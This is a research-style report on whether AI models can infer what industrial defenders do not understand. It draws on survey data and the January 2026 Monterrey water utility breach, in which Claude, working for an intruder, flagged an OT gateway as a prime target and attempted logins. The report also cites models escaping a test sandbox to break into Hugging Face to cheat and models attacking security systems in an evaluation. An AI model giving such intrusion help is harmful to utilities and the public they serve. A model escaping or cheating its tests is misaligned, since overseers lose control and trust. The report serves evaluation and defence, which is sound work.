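# AI Models That Infer What Defenders Do Not Understand: Evidence, Measurement and Safeguards

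## What the capability is and the terms needed to discuss it

Water utilities, power stations and factories use some computers for email, payroll and customer accounts, and others to control equipment such as valves and pumps. An intruder who gets into the office computers and wants to reach the control computers has to learn which machines connect to them, how well those machines are protected, and who is responsible for each one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may help an intruder work this out, as well as write the necessary code.

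Can an AI model tell an intruder which systems the defenders have forgotten, misunderstand, or wrongly believe a colleague is watching? If so, should its developer test for this ability before and after release, as developers already do for skill at finding software flaws? The question comes from a real case, the January 2026 intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. Discussing it requires some terms from industrial control and AI testing.

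### Office networks and control systems

Information technology (IT) is the computers and networks an organisation uses for office work, records and communication. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes such as pumping water. A fault in IT may delay wages, but one in OT can injure someone. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, stress this danger in guidance they wrote with seven other government bodies. Their examples of what OT runs include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic.

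The guidance arranges this equipment by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that divides an industrial organisation into levels. Level 0, at the bottom, contains field devices, such as sensors that measure the water in a tank and actuators that move a valve. Level 1 contains the industrial controllers, mainly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small, rugged computers that read the sensors and drive the actuators according to a stored program. Level 2 contains supervisory systems, including the screens on which operators watch the process and change its settings. Engineers call many of these systems SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. Level 3 covers the whole site and typically includes a historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business IT.

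Suppose a tank runs low one night. A sensor registers the drop, a PLC starts a pump, the operator sees the pump running on a SCADA screen, and the historian stores the reading. The next morning, someone in the office copies the night's figures into a spreadsheet for the monthly report. Only that last step crosses from OT to IT. It works because someone installed a gateway, a machine or program connected to both networks that passes data from one to the other, often translating between formats.

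Gateways give managers production figures and let suppliers service their equipment remotely. Each gateway needs an owner, but it may not have one, because the office team may see it as plant equipment while the engineers see it as a server, and servers are the office team's job. An organisation can therefore have a clear diagram of the connections and still be confused about who is responsible for them. For this reason, the term "IT/OT boundary" covers both the systems and connections through which the two networks exchange data and the division of responsibility between the teams that run them.

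### Three kinds of inference

For example, an auditor walking round a hospital finds a backup generator behind the kitchens. She traces what it feeds and learns that the operating theatres depend on it. The last service tag is four years old, so it may well not start. She then reads the maintenance plans of two departments and finds that both leave the generator out. The buildings department counts it as medical equipment, while the medical equipment department counts it as part of the building, so each assumes the other maintains it. Neither department has lied or been especially lazy, and they won't discover the mistake until the power fails.

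The auditor has made three judgments that are worth keeping apart:

- **Asset recognition** is working out what a system is and why it matters to the organisation. She did this when she connected the generator to the operating theatres.
- **Weakness inference** is judging how well a system is protected, or in her case maintained. The service tag gave her that.
- **Knowledge inference** is judging what the people in charge do and do not understand about their own systems. She got there by comparing the two plans.

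She found a blind spot by comparing the plans. A blind spot is a part of an organisation's systems that its defenders do not see, do not understand or wrongly believe someone else covers.

A weakness and a blind spot often occur together, but either can exist without the other. If the hospital knows its generator is decrepit and has ordered a new one, it has a weakness but no blind spot. The manufacturer might instead be servicing the machine under a warranty everyone has forgotten, which is a blind spot even though nothing is wrong yet. The difference matters to an intruder because defenders may be watching a weakness they know about, and may soon fix it, but are unlikely to notice someone using a system they do not know exists.

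Of the three, knowledge inference is the hardest to establish. A label can identify a machine and an old software version can show that it is weak, and both are facts about equipment. A claim about what people understand rests on indirect signs, such as two documents that disagree or a procedure that sends questions to an employee who left years ago. It is also easy to fake. Anyone who has read a little about industrial security can announce that the office team probably does not understand the plant. That will often be true, and it takes no look at the organisation in question. Had the auditor declared before her visit that hospitals neglect their generators, she would have deserved no credit for being right. In the strict sense, then, a model shows knowledge inference only when its judgment depends on something it found in this particular organisation, and would have come out differently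 had the finding been different. (Checking that is a problem of test design, and not a small one.)

None of the three includes engineering knowledge, meaning understanding a physical process well enough to predict what a change in its controls will do. The auditor can discover that nobody owns the generator without knowing what would happen on the wards if it ran at the wrong voltage. An intruder at a pumping station can lack the same kind of knowledge.

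Claims about AI and industrial intrusions tend to treat these abilities as one. For each incident, experiment and test score in the following sections, the question is which of the three kinds of inference it shows.

### Agents, capability and misalignment

CISA and ASD's ACSC define an AI agent as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own with the help of AI models. In practice, an agent is usually a language model working in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next until it finishes or gets stuck. An agent can therefore gather its own evidence for an inference. A chatbot, which answers questions, can judge only what the intruder pastes in, whereas an agent with access to a file store can read all of it, including routine maintenance records that a person in a hurry would skip.

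A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it measures a model's skill against the constraints that make the harm difficult. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens some constraint on a believable path to harm. In the primer's metaphor, the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the money, skill and access that actor can use to reach it. Every actor already has some rungs, and the evaluator's job is to find out which of the missing ones the model supplies.

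A criminal who wants to cut off a city's water supply may understand office networks but have never seen a pumping station. He then doesn't know, among other things, which of several hundred machines leads to the plant or which of them nobody monitors. Without a model, he might need an insider or weeks of reading to find out. If he gets the answer from a model in an afternoon, the model has removed a bottleneck without writing any code. He may still be unable to do anything useful with the pumps once he reaches them, in which case that obstacle still prevents the harm. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to record the change in speed, scale or expertise, along with the human effort and physical obstacles that remain. It also wants them to compare what novices, experts and organisations can do with and without the model. This difference is usually called uplift.

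The primer also has evaluators ask whether the same capability strengthens the defence. Knowledge inference plainly does, since a utility would pay a good auditor to find a system that two departments each leave to the other. A high score would therefore not by itself be a reason to keep a model from the public.

Capability is separate from misalignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that lists blind spots for a criminal has done what its user wanted, and the danger comes from what it can do. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing a model called Astra for release, reports tests of both. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems within reach as bait. An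 earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards. Astra, though more capable, never did so in this test.

The two risks can still occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. CSIS treats this as a case of both dangerous capability and misalignment. The main concern with knowledge inference is a human intruder using a helpful model, but an agent trying to evade its own overseers could also use this skill.

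### Cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which states what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds safeguards or holds it back. These trigger points are called capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve developers with a framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' thresholds for cyberattacks and found two recurring ideas: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack with no human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, as a major marker.

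OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of useful flaws. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days across many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. In a later post, OpenAI explained High in plainer terms that include meaningful help with stealthy "enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". This is about as close as its public wording comes to addressing the IT/OT boundary.

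On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, still using the 2025 wording, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It had classified earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

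The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has moved cyber offence to a separate, tiered Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a legal requirement. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. It has four others: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

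OpenAI's thresholds, Google's and those of the other companies in the Frontier Model Forum comparison don't mention inference about what defenders understand. A few come close. Microsoft's Medium level includes generic target identification and planning, which is roughly asset recognition, but Microsoft ranks it below the levels that call for real concern. Google tracks "situational awareness", which it defines as a model's ability to discover and use details of its own deployment, because it worries that the model might escape human control. The skill may well be similar, but the model would be applying it to a different organisation.

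The omission matters because many of the thresholds depend on attacks against hardened targets, and a gateway that nobody owns is not one. A model could be much better than its predecessor at finding undefended places but no better at breaking strong defences, and it would come no closer to OpenAI's Critical level. It might come closer to the High level, since ignorance of the target is surely one of the bottlenecks that limit intruders, but a tester would have to choose to read the wording that way.

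Naming this ability separately is useful because a model can complete an entire attack in a test without showing it. The model must have made whatever inferences the attack required, but some tests contain nothing about defenders to infer. A simulated network with no staff, budget or history, for example, has machines and weaknesses but no defenders whose understanding could be limited.

OpenAI's own criteria also partly explain the gap. The company makes a capability a formal tracked category only if it can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential harm, and the harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Knowledge inference can't meet the measurement condition until someone builds a test for it. The severity condition may be harder to meet, because even a serious emergency such as a city losing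 water for two days would probably fall short.

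## How well industrial organisations understand their own control systems

Many utilities and factories seem not to know what connects their offices to their plants and who looks after each connection. If most of them did know, an intruder would gain little from a model that excelled at knowledge inference. Evidence of these gaps comes mostly from surveys, in which staff describe their own organisations, and from security firms that inspect industrial networks for paying customers.

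### What staff report

The SANS Institute, an American company that trains security professionals, surveys industrial organisations every year. Its report on the security of industrial control systems (ICS), *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), gives answers from 330 people in energy, government and other sectors. Only 13% said they could follow an intrusion from the first entry to the effects on the plant. Another 42% had a partial view with major gaps, and 31% had little or no shared view across their IT and industrial networks.

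Fewer respondents claimed full visibility at the level closer to the machinery. At Level 3 of the Purdue Model, where the data historian usually sits, 20% claimed it, compared with 10% at Level 2, where operators watch the process and change its settings. For remote sites, such as outlying pumping stations, 18% said their monitoring covered most or all of the equipment.

Records have gaps too. In the same survey, 31% of respondents had no formal central list of the remote connections into their OT, or no list at all. Unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of the incidents reported that year. Someone at the plant may still know about an unlisted connection, but a colleague investigating an intrusion at night may be unable to reach them.

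SANS repeated the survey in 2026 with 696 respondents. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reported that 13% again claimed full visibility. Half of the 2025 respondents had recently installed or expanded tools for listing and monitoring their equipment, so one might have hoped for a higher figure. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and even in a random sample of 330, chance could move a figure of 13% by three or four points. The 2026 result is therefore stronger evidence that full visibility is still rare than that the tools don't help, for which it is weak evidence.

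*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS also questioned a smaller group of security chiefs, all of whom expected their plants to keep running if intruders took over the whole office network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely with the control systems cut off from IT, and 62% expected to get by temporarily on manual controls. The 696 practitioners were less sure. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, while another 34% thought they could partly manage it and 40% did not know.

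The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the chiefs were thinking about losing the office network, while the practitioners had to imagine losing central control of the plant as well. A chief who expects to work by hand "temporarily" may also mean for one day.

The 40% who did not know are more interesting, but how to interpret their answer depends on who they were. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls. Muncaster describes them as IT and security professionals, and in the 2025 edition the four most common roles were all security jobs. A security analyst may not know whether the pumps can run by hand even though an operator in the same organisation does. That could still delay the analyst's decision about whether to cut the connection to the plant, and an intruder could exploit the delay.

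*Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders by Honeywell, which makes industrial control equipment and sells security for it. In the survey, 88% called their operational technology (OT) security programme mature, while 21% had a complete inventory of their OT. At least two-thirds therefore called their programme mature without having a full list of what it protects. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which 68% of infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset. Both surveys asked about complete coverage, so a plant that has lost track of one thermostat is counted the same way as one that has lost track of a control room.

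### What inspectors find

Questionnaires record what people believe about their networks. Dragos, an American firm that sells OT monitoring and investigates industrial break-ins, also examines the networks themselves. According to its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, 81% of the firm's service reports identified poor separation between IT and OT. In 56% of its penetration tests, where Dragos staff play the intruder, the defenders did not notice activity that used ordinary administrative tools. Fewer than 5% could identify equipment that had reached the end of its life or lost its maker's support.

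Of the incidents that Dragos investigated in 2025, 30% began with trouble in the plant, such as inconsistent readings or failed hardware, that the owners could not explain because nobody had collected the necessary data. In practice exercises, 82% of owners had no clear criteria for when odd behaviour in the plant should lead to a security investigation. An operator at such a site who sees a strange pressure reading has to guess whether to call a mechanic or the security team.

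Dragos's publications are sometimes inconsistent about what its numbers measure. The *Frontlines* article reports substantial deficiencies in visibility and monitoring in 46% of architecture reviews. Dragos's *Launched* (2026), the announcement of its annual report, gives 46% as the share of assessments that found *adequate* monitoring. This discrepancy makes little difference, since the failure rate is 46% in one version and 54% in the other. The discrepancy in the 56% figure matters more. The web page for Dragos's *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) gives it as the share who cannot see below the IT/OT boundary, which is a much broader failure than failing to detect a tester.

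Dragos's estimates for the whole world differ even more. The *Year in Review* page puts the share of OT networks with visibility at 30%, while Dragos's *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10% have meaningful monitoring. "Visibility" and "meaningful monitoring" may well mean different things, but a threefold difference makes either number a poor basis for a claim about industry as a whole. The findings from Dragos's own engagements are more reliable, but they describe customers, who may be worse than average because they called after a break-in, or better than average because they could afford an assessment.

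Forescout, another security vendor, analysed how organisations divide their networks into segments, the sections within which machines can communicate freely. Its main finding is the title of Kovacs (2026), *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, which also reports that OT often shares a segment with other company equipment. Because Forescout measured the networks themselves, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own programme. It shows that the boundary between OT and other equipment is porous, but not whether the owners know this, since an engineer may have put two machines on the same segment deliberately and written down the reason.

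Government inspections are valuable here because the inspectors have nothing to sell. In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard published the results of a threat hunt, a search for hidden intruders, at one American infrastructure operator (CISA and USCG, 2025). They found no intruder, but they did find too little logging and too weak a separation between IT and OT, which matches the vendors' account. A single case isn't enough to estimate how common these problems are, and the limited logging makes it harder to be sure that nobody was there.

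### Whose figures these are

Almost every number above comes from an organisation that stands to gain from alarming readers. Acronis, a security and backup company, sponsored the 2025 SANS survey. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) lists Claroty, which sells protection for industrial equipment, as a sponsor of the 2026 survey. SANS and Dragos are also not independent sources, because Christopher, who wrote both SANS reports, used to work at Dragos, and Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, teaches for SANS and contributed a commentary to the 2025 report.

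Commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions a survey includes than to lead anyone to invent answers, and nothing here suggests that anyone did. The questions focus heavily on problems that a monitoring product can fix. Vendors have less reason to ask what operators know, such as which valve to close during a night shift.

Respondents also select themselves, and results vary widely with who replies. In the 2026 SANS survey, 34% of respondents reported an OT incident in the past year. In Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026), 58% of 2,000 business and technology leaders reported an attack that affected their operational environments. The surveys used different wording, but the 24-point gap is still large.

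Some of the reporting is also careless. In the text of the 2025 SANS report, Christopher writes that organisations that felt fully prepared were 66% more likely than others to include field technicians in their exercises, while a highlighted box in the same report gives the figure as seven times more likely. The direction of the finding may be right, but its size is too unreliable to support an argument.

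The evidence supports only a modest conclusion. Several groups using different methods, including one with no product to sell, found incomplete records, poor monitoring near the machinery and weak separation between the networks. The individual percentages are much less reliable than this overall pattern.

### Unmonitored is not the same as misunderstood

An organisation can monitor its control system thoroughly and still not understand it well enough to recognise an attack. A refinery might record every message on its control network but employ nobody who can tell a routine adjustment from a hostile one. By contrast, a village pumping station might have no security sensors but a technician who has looked after it for twenty years and would notice at once if a pump started at the wrong hour.

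The refinery's problem is apparently common. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026), a commentary on Dragos's findings, describes incidents in which "no one knew what they were looking at". It also describes security teams that detect an intruder's access but know too little about the industrial process to see why it matters, so the intruder keeps that access while production continues. SANS sells courses that teach this kind of understanding, so it has a commercial reason to stress the point. However, this diagnosis does less to help sell monitoring equipment than most of the others do.

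An intruder who notices the pumping station's missing sensors is making a weakness inference, while one who works out from past alerts that the refinery's staff will dismiss the next alert is making a knowledge inference. Figures such as the 13% with full visibility are therefore more informative about how much weakness inference could find than about how much knowledge inference could.

There are fewer figures on understanding. They include the 40% who did not know whether their plant could run by hand and the 82% with no criteria for investigating odd behaviour. In the 2025 SANS survey, 45% of respondents agreed that IT security staff understood and respected the constraints on OT. The share was 57% among those whose organisation had an incident plan written for its control systems. Respondents ticked whichever statements applied, so a blank box may reflect haste rather than disagreement.

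A lack of monitoring can leave staff without an understanding of their plant, even if they once knew it well. Data from control systems is often lost unless somebody captures it at the time, according to Dragos. Without monitoring, staff may therefore never learn why a pump stopped, and after a few such episodes they may come to accept unexplained stoppages as normal.

No survey cited here directly measures how often one team wrongly believes that another is looking after a particular machine, although that would be the most relevant measure. It would require asking both teams about the same machine and comparing their answers. The existing surveys question only one person per organisation, or at least don't compare colleagues' answers.

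The high rates also mean a generic guess would often be right. On networks like those Dragos inspected, a model that always answered "the separation is poor" would be right about four times in five.

### Why the gap persists

Part of the cause is that the two teams have different priorities. An office security team worries most about confidentiality, and it usually fixes a weakness by installing an update and restarting the machine overnight. Plant engineers worry about safety and keeping the process running. In a plant, a restart may mean a day of lost production, and a scan that wouldn't affect an office computer can disturb an old controller. The engineers therefore have good reason to keep the security team's tools out of the plant, but this means the security team learns less about what is in there. The SANS Institute lists safety and stability, along with old technology, among the things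 that limit visibility in OT.

The age of control systems makes the difference worse. Christopher notes that many have lifetimes of decades. When asked what stood in the way of secure remote access, 46% of the 2025 respondents named compatibility with old systems. Only a lack of time, money and staff was named more often, at 60%. If a controller has run for twenty-five years, its documentation may also be lost and the engineer who installed it may have retired.

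Undocumented knowledge of these systems is often held by individual employees. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe operational risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence. Christopher told Muncaster's publication that most of the industry has yet to work out who holds "the knowledge that is not written down". This dependence is a risk even without an intruder, because veterans retire.

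Suppliers and contractors hold some of the knowledge. If their main automation supplier disappeared, 58% of respondents said they would be unable to operate within a year, and 10% said they could carry on indefinitely. Only 20% had a fully working programme for managing risks from suppliers. According to the SANS Institute, engineering firms and other contractors often hold detailed documentation and trusted access for many plants at once. A contractor may therefore understand a customer's gateway better than either of the customer's own teams does. An intruder who breaks into the contractor's systems can read the same documents.

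Authority is also divided. The IT team often answers to a chief information officer and the engineers to a plant manager, so a dispute over a gateway may have to be escalated far up the organisation to reach someone in charge of both. The SANS Institute reports that delays in real incidents and exercises often come from uncertainty over who leads the response and who may isolate the control systems. Exercises could settle this in advance, but they often leave out the people who run the plant. In the 2026 survey, security chiefs said their OT exercises required the office security team in 83% of cases, and plant managers and frontline operators in 58%.

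Organisations can also overlook control equipment because of how they classify it. In announcing its 2026 report, Dragos (2026) described organisations that classify engineers' workstations and operators' screens as IT because these machines run Windows. When intruders disable one of them, the organisation records an IT incident, even though the machine was used to control the plant. Responsibility in effect depends on the operating system, and the team responsible may not know what the machine does.

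In the 2025 survey, 62% of staff described their organisation's security culture across IT, OT and management as strong or improving. Most of them chose "improving", however, an answer people can choose without much evidence of progress.

### Obscurity as protection

The same confusion can hinder an intruder, because plants differ from one another and much of their equipment is unfamiliar to anyone trained on office networks. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, says isolation and complexity once gave industry a thin layer of security. He cites Dragos's annual report as evidence that they no longer do.

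The evidence in that report supports a weaker conclusion, that obscurity slows capable groups without stopping them. Dragos describes one group that surveyed American industrial equipment from March to July 2025, and others that stole network diagrams, alarm data and information about processes. Intruders would hardly spend months on this if obscurity didn't hinder them. It probably hinders less capable groups more. In *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, the FBI, CISA and NSA judge these activists' attacks less sophisticated and less damaging than those of advanced persistent threat groups, the well-resourced intruders that states often back. Obscurity may be one reason for this, and the activists' limited engineering knowledge may be another.

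How long this protection lasts depends on where the obscure facts are kept. If they are in manuals, diagrams and old emails, the obstacle is mainly the labour of finding and reading them, which language models do quickly. If they are only in a veteran employee's memory, a model with stolen files cannot recover them, though it may notice from the files that difficult questions all went to the same person. Keeping the facts only in memory probably hurts the defenders more than the intruder, because the defenders need them to get the plant running again.

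### What official guidance asks for

Official advice has therefore moved firmly towards documentation. In August 2025 CISA and partner agencies published *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity*, which asks owners to keep an asset inventory, a regularly updated list of their systems, hardware and software sorted by function and importance. The agencies treat assigning responsibilities as part of the task. This matters at the boundary, because listing machines without recording who is responsible for them would leave the gateway problem unsolved.

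The following month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners called for more than an inventory in *Creating and Maintaining a Definitive View of Your Operational Technology Architecture*. They want a record that also covers how systems connect and what risks outside suppliers bring, and they urge IT and OT teams to work on it together. For a gateway listed in an inventory, this record should also show what the gateway connects and which contractor can reach it.

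SANS's recommendations, summarised by Muncaster, address knowledge that is not recorded in any list. SANS advises owners to test their recovery plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, and to map their dependence on particular people and suppliers.

The evidence that such measures work is suggestive at best. Among respondents to the 2026 survey who test their plans annually and fully include OT in them, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, against 27% of all respondents. These are predictions by the people who made the plans. The group is also small, at most about 110 people, because only 16% of respondents fully include OT in their plans.

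Dragos reports that organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in OT in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across industry. However, the same announcement also uses 42 days for how long ransomware stayed in OT environments, which may not be the same quantity. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your security program knows about the firewall*, reports survey data linking poor visibility of OT to longer outages. Monitoring may explain only part of these differences, because organisations that can afford good monitoring can usually also afford more staff and spare equipment.

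A good record would also be useful to an intruder, so the British guidance tells owners to protect the information as well as collect it. A stolen record would make asset recognition almost trivial for a person or a model. An accurate record should leave less for knowledge inference to find, because fewer machines will lack an owner. An outdated one is worse, because it still shows an intruder where the important systems are, and wherever it disagrees with the maintenance log, it also shows what the organisation has lost track of.

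## The January 2026 intrusion at the Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, a public utility that provides water and drainage to about five million people in northern Mexico (Expert Insights, *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach*, 2026). The intruder asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to survey the network. Claude found a machine that connected the offices to the systems running the water supply and rated it an important target, although the intruder had not asked about industrial equipment. Claude then tried to get into the machine and failed.

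Most public information about the intrusion comes from two security companies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, uncovered the wider campaign that included the utility. It then brought in Dragos to work out how close the intruder had come to the control systems.

### The campaign against Mexican government bodies

Gambit could study the campaign in detail because the operator carelessly left conversation logs with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. Gambit published its first findings in late February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* summarises both. The campaign ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026, and the intruder took mainly personal data, including about 195 million identities and tax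 records. Live Science attributes the campaign to a small group, while Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* describes a single operator.

The operator used two commercial models, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude did most of the hands-on work, which meant planning, writing software and running commands on the victims' machines. GPT-4.1 processed the stolen material. A 17,550-line program fed it data from 305 internal servers and produced 2,597 reports, which the operator then gave to Claude. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the operator learned from these reports "exactly which internal targets to attack next", according to Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach*. The operator was therefore using models to pick out valuable machines across the wider campaign, not only at the water utility.

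Sources disagree about the number of victims. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's figure as nine government agencies. On the web page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos counts eleven government organisations plus the utility. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* gives at least ten agencies, one of them a financial institution. SC Media lists the Monterrey utility among the victims in Gambit's findings, so Gambit's nine may include it. Without the utility, Gambit's count would then be eight, three fewer than Dragos's eleven. None of these sources explains the difference, which could simply depend on whether a state government is counted as one victim or several.

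Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute, two of the supposed victims, denied the reported breach, according to SC Media. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the breach as real despite the denials. The entry adds little evidence, because an AI system wrote its reasoning from the same published claims.

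Trend Micro, another security company, has better evidence. *Vibe Hacking* describes how the company found the operator's conversations with Claude on a server the operator had left exposed. The conversations showed intrusions at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January, and the details matched the published accounts of the campaign. Anthropic also investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, according to a press report that Bruce Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Given this evidence, it is hard to believe that the campaign was invented. A particular agency's denial could still be correct, since Trend Micro does not name the six bodies.

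### What happened inside the utility

Dragos examined more than 350 files and other traces of the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. According to HEAL Security, the material came from the intruder's infrastructure and included logs of interactions with the models.

Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that, once inside the office network, the operator told Claude to gather intelligence across it. While doing so, Claude came across a server running an industrial gateway and its management platform. The gateway passed data to the business side and let staff monitor and control industrial equipment from a web page inside the company network.

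Claude recognised that the gateway probably led to the control systems and assessed it as a possible "crown jewel", security jargon for an organisation's most critical asset. It examined the gateway's protections, judged the login a promising way in, and consulted the manufacturer's documentation. Two rounds of login attempts failed, and the operator went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, which summarises Dragos's full report.

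Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached any control system or even gained a view of the utility's industrial systems. It based this finding on the intruder's files and does not describe examining the plant itself. The files are still fairly good evidence, because the intruder would probably have left some record of a success. Trend Micro found that the intruder kept a folder for each victim and had Claude record its progress there so that it could resume unfinished work.

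The office network fared worse, in a compromise that Dragos calls significant. A table of the campaign's victims published by the security vendor SOCRadar lists procurement records and suppliers' bids among the data the intruder took from the utility.

### Recognising the gateway

The case is good evidence of asset recognition. Claude worked out what the gateway was and why it mattered, and according to Dragos it did so within hours of the break-in.

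The gateway was probably not difficult to identify. It was a commercial product documented by its maker, so anyone who noticed its name could have looked it up in a few minutes. But the operator was hunting for tax records and had little reason to investigate an unfamiliar server at a water company. A model, by contrast, can recognize what many industrial products are for without looking them up.

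According to SecurityWeek, Claude rated the gateway highly because of its relevance to critical national infrastructure, which would be true of a similar gateway at almost any water utility. An engineer at the utility would have started by asking which pumps or treatment works depended on this one, and what would happen to the city's supply if it failed. Neither Dragos's account nor the coverage of its report describes Claude working out either.

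There is also some evidence of weakness inference, since Claude examined this particular gateway and based its judgment on how the login worked. The judgment was partly right at best, because every attempt failed. A simple login can still keep attackers out if whoever set it up was careful, and Claude apparently could not tell from outside whether they had been. This case is therefore not a confirmed example of Claude correctly judging the gateway to be poorly protected. One failure does not show that its judgment was poor, though, because an expert might have judged the same way.

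### No published evidence of knowledge inference

Dragos describes Claude reasoning about a machine, its importance and its login, but not about the people responsible for the machine. Neither Dragos's account nor the coverage of the full Dragos and Gambit reports shows Claude working out what the utility's staff did not understand.

Some of Claude's attempts on the gateway would have worked only if staff had been careless in setting it up. These attempts are the closest the case comes to knowledge inference, but they do not meet the strict standard because anyone could make the same guess about any plant. Claude also used information specific to the utility in its attempts, but there is no sign that it used this information to judge what anyone knew.

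Evidence of knowledge inference would instead show a model identifying a blind spot from facts about this utility. Claude would have done this if it had read in the stolen procurement records that the gateway's maintenance contract had lapsed, noticed that the office team's list of servers omitted the gateway, and concluded that neither the contractor nor the office team was maintaining it. The intruder did take procurement records, so some of the necessary information may have been available, but no published account describes either model using it in this way.

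Even if Claude had made such a claim, outsiders could not check it. Dragos does not report who looked after the gateway, whether the office team knew what it did, or whether anyone noticed the login attempts. The staff may have understood the gateway well, and the fact that the login attempts failed is slight evidence that they did.

The published record doesn't mention Claude making such an inference, but that is only weak evidence that it never did. Dragos wanted to know how close the intruder came to the control systems and had little reason to look for remarks about the staff's understanding. The interaction logs still existed in the spring of 2026. Someone at Gambit or Dragos could reread them for passages where a model comments on what the defenders know, and note what each comment was based on. This would take much less work than building a new test, although the logs would not show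 whether the comments were true.

### How much the operator directed

Dragos's publications vary in how much they attribute to the model. In *AI in the Breach*, the operator "tasked" Claude with the survey and Claude then "independently" recognised the gateway's importance. The page for the full report emphasises what the AI did "without being asked". On another page promoting the same report, Dragos writes that an AI "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems". This last version is too strong, because Claude targeted a gateway and never reached the control systems behind it. Dragos also writes in *AI in the Breach* that its investigations have not found autonomous AI compromising and disrupting infrastructure.

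The claim that Claude acted unprompted is true in a narrow sense. As SecurityWeek reports, the operator did not ask it to look for OT. But the operator did ask for a survey of a newly breached network, which an intruder would want in order to find what is worth attacking. *AI in the Breach* only paraphrases the instruction, so readers cannot tell whether it asked for a ranking of targets. Claude may also have had general guidance already. According to Miranda (2026), in the Thomson Reuters Institute analysis *USMCA in the age of AI*, the operator added notes on penetration testing to Claude's standing instructions early in the campaign. It is unclear whether those notes still applied at the utility.

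So Claude chose the gateway, but within a task that the operator had set. The result is still notable because Claude noticed that the gateway mattered while looking for anything of value in Monterrey, which is harder than finding an industrial gateway on request.

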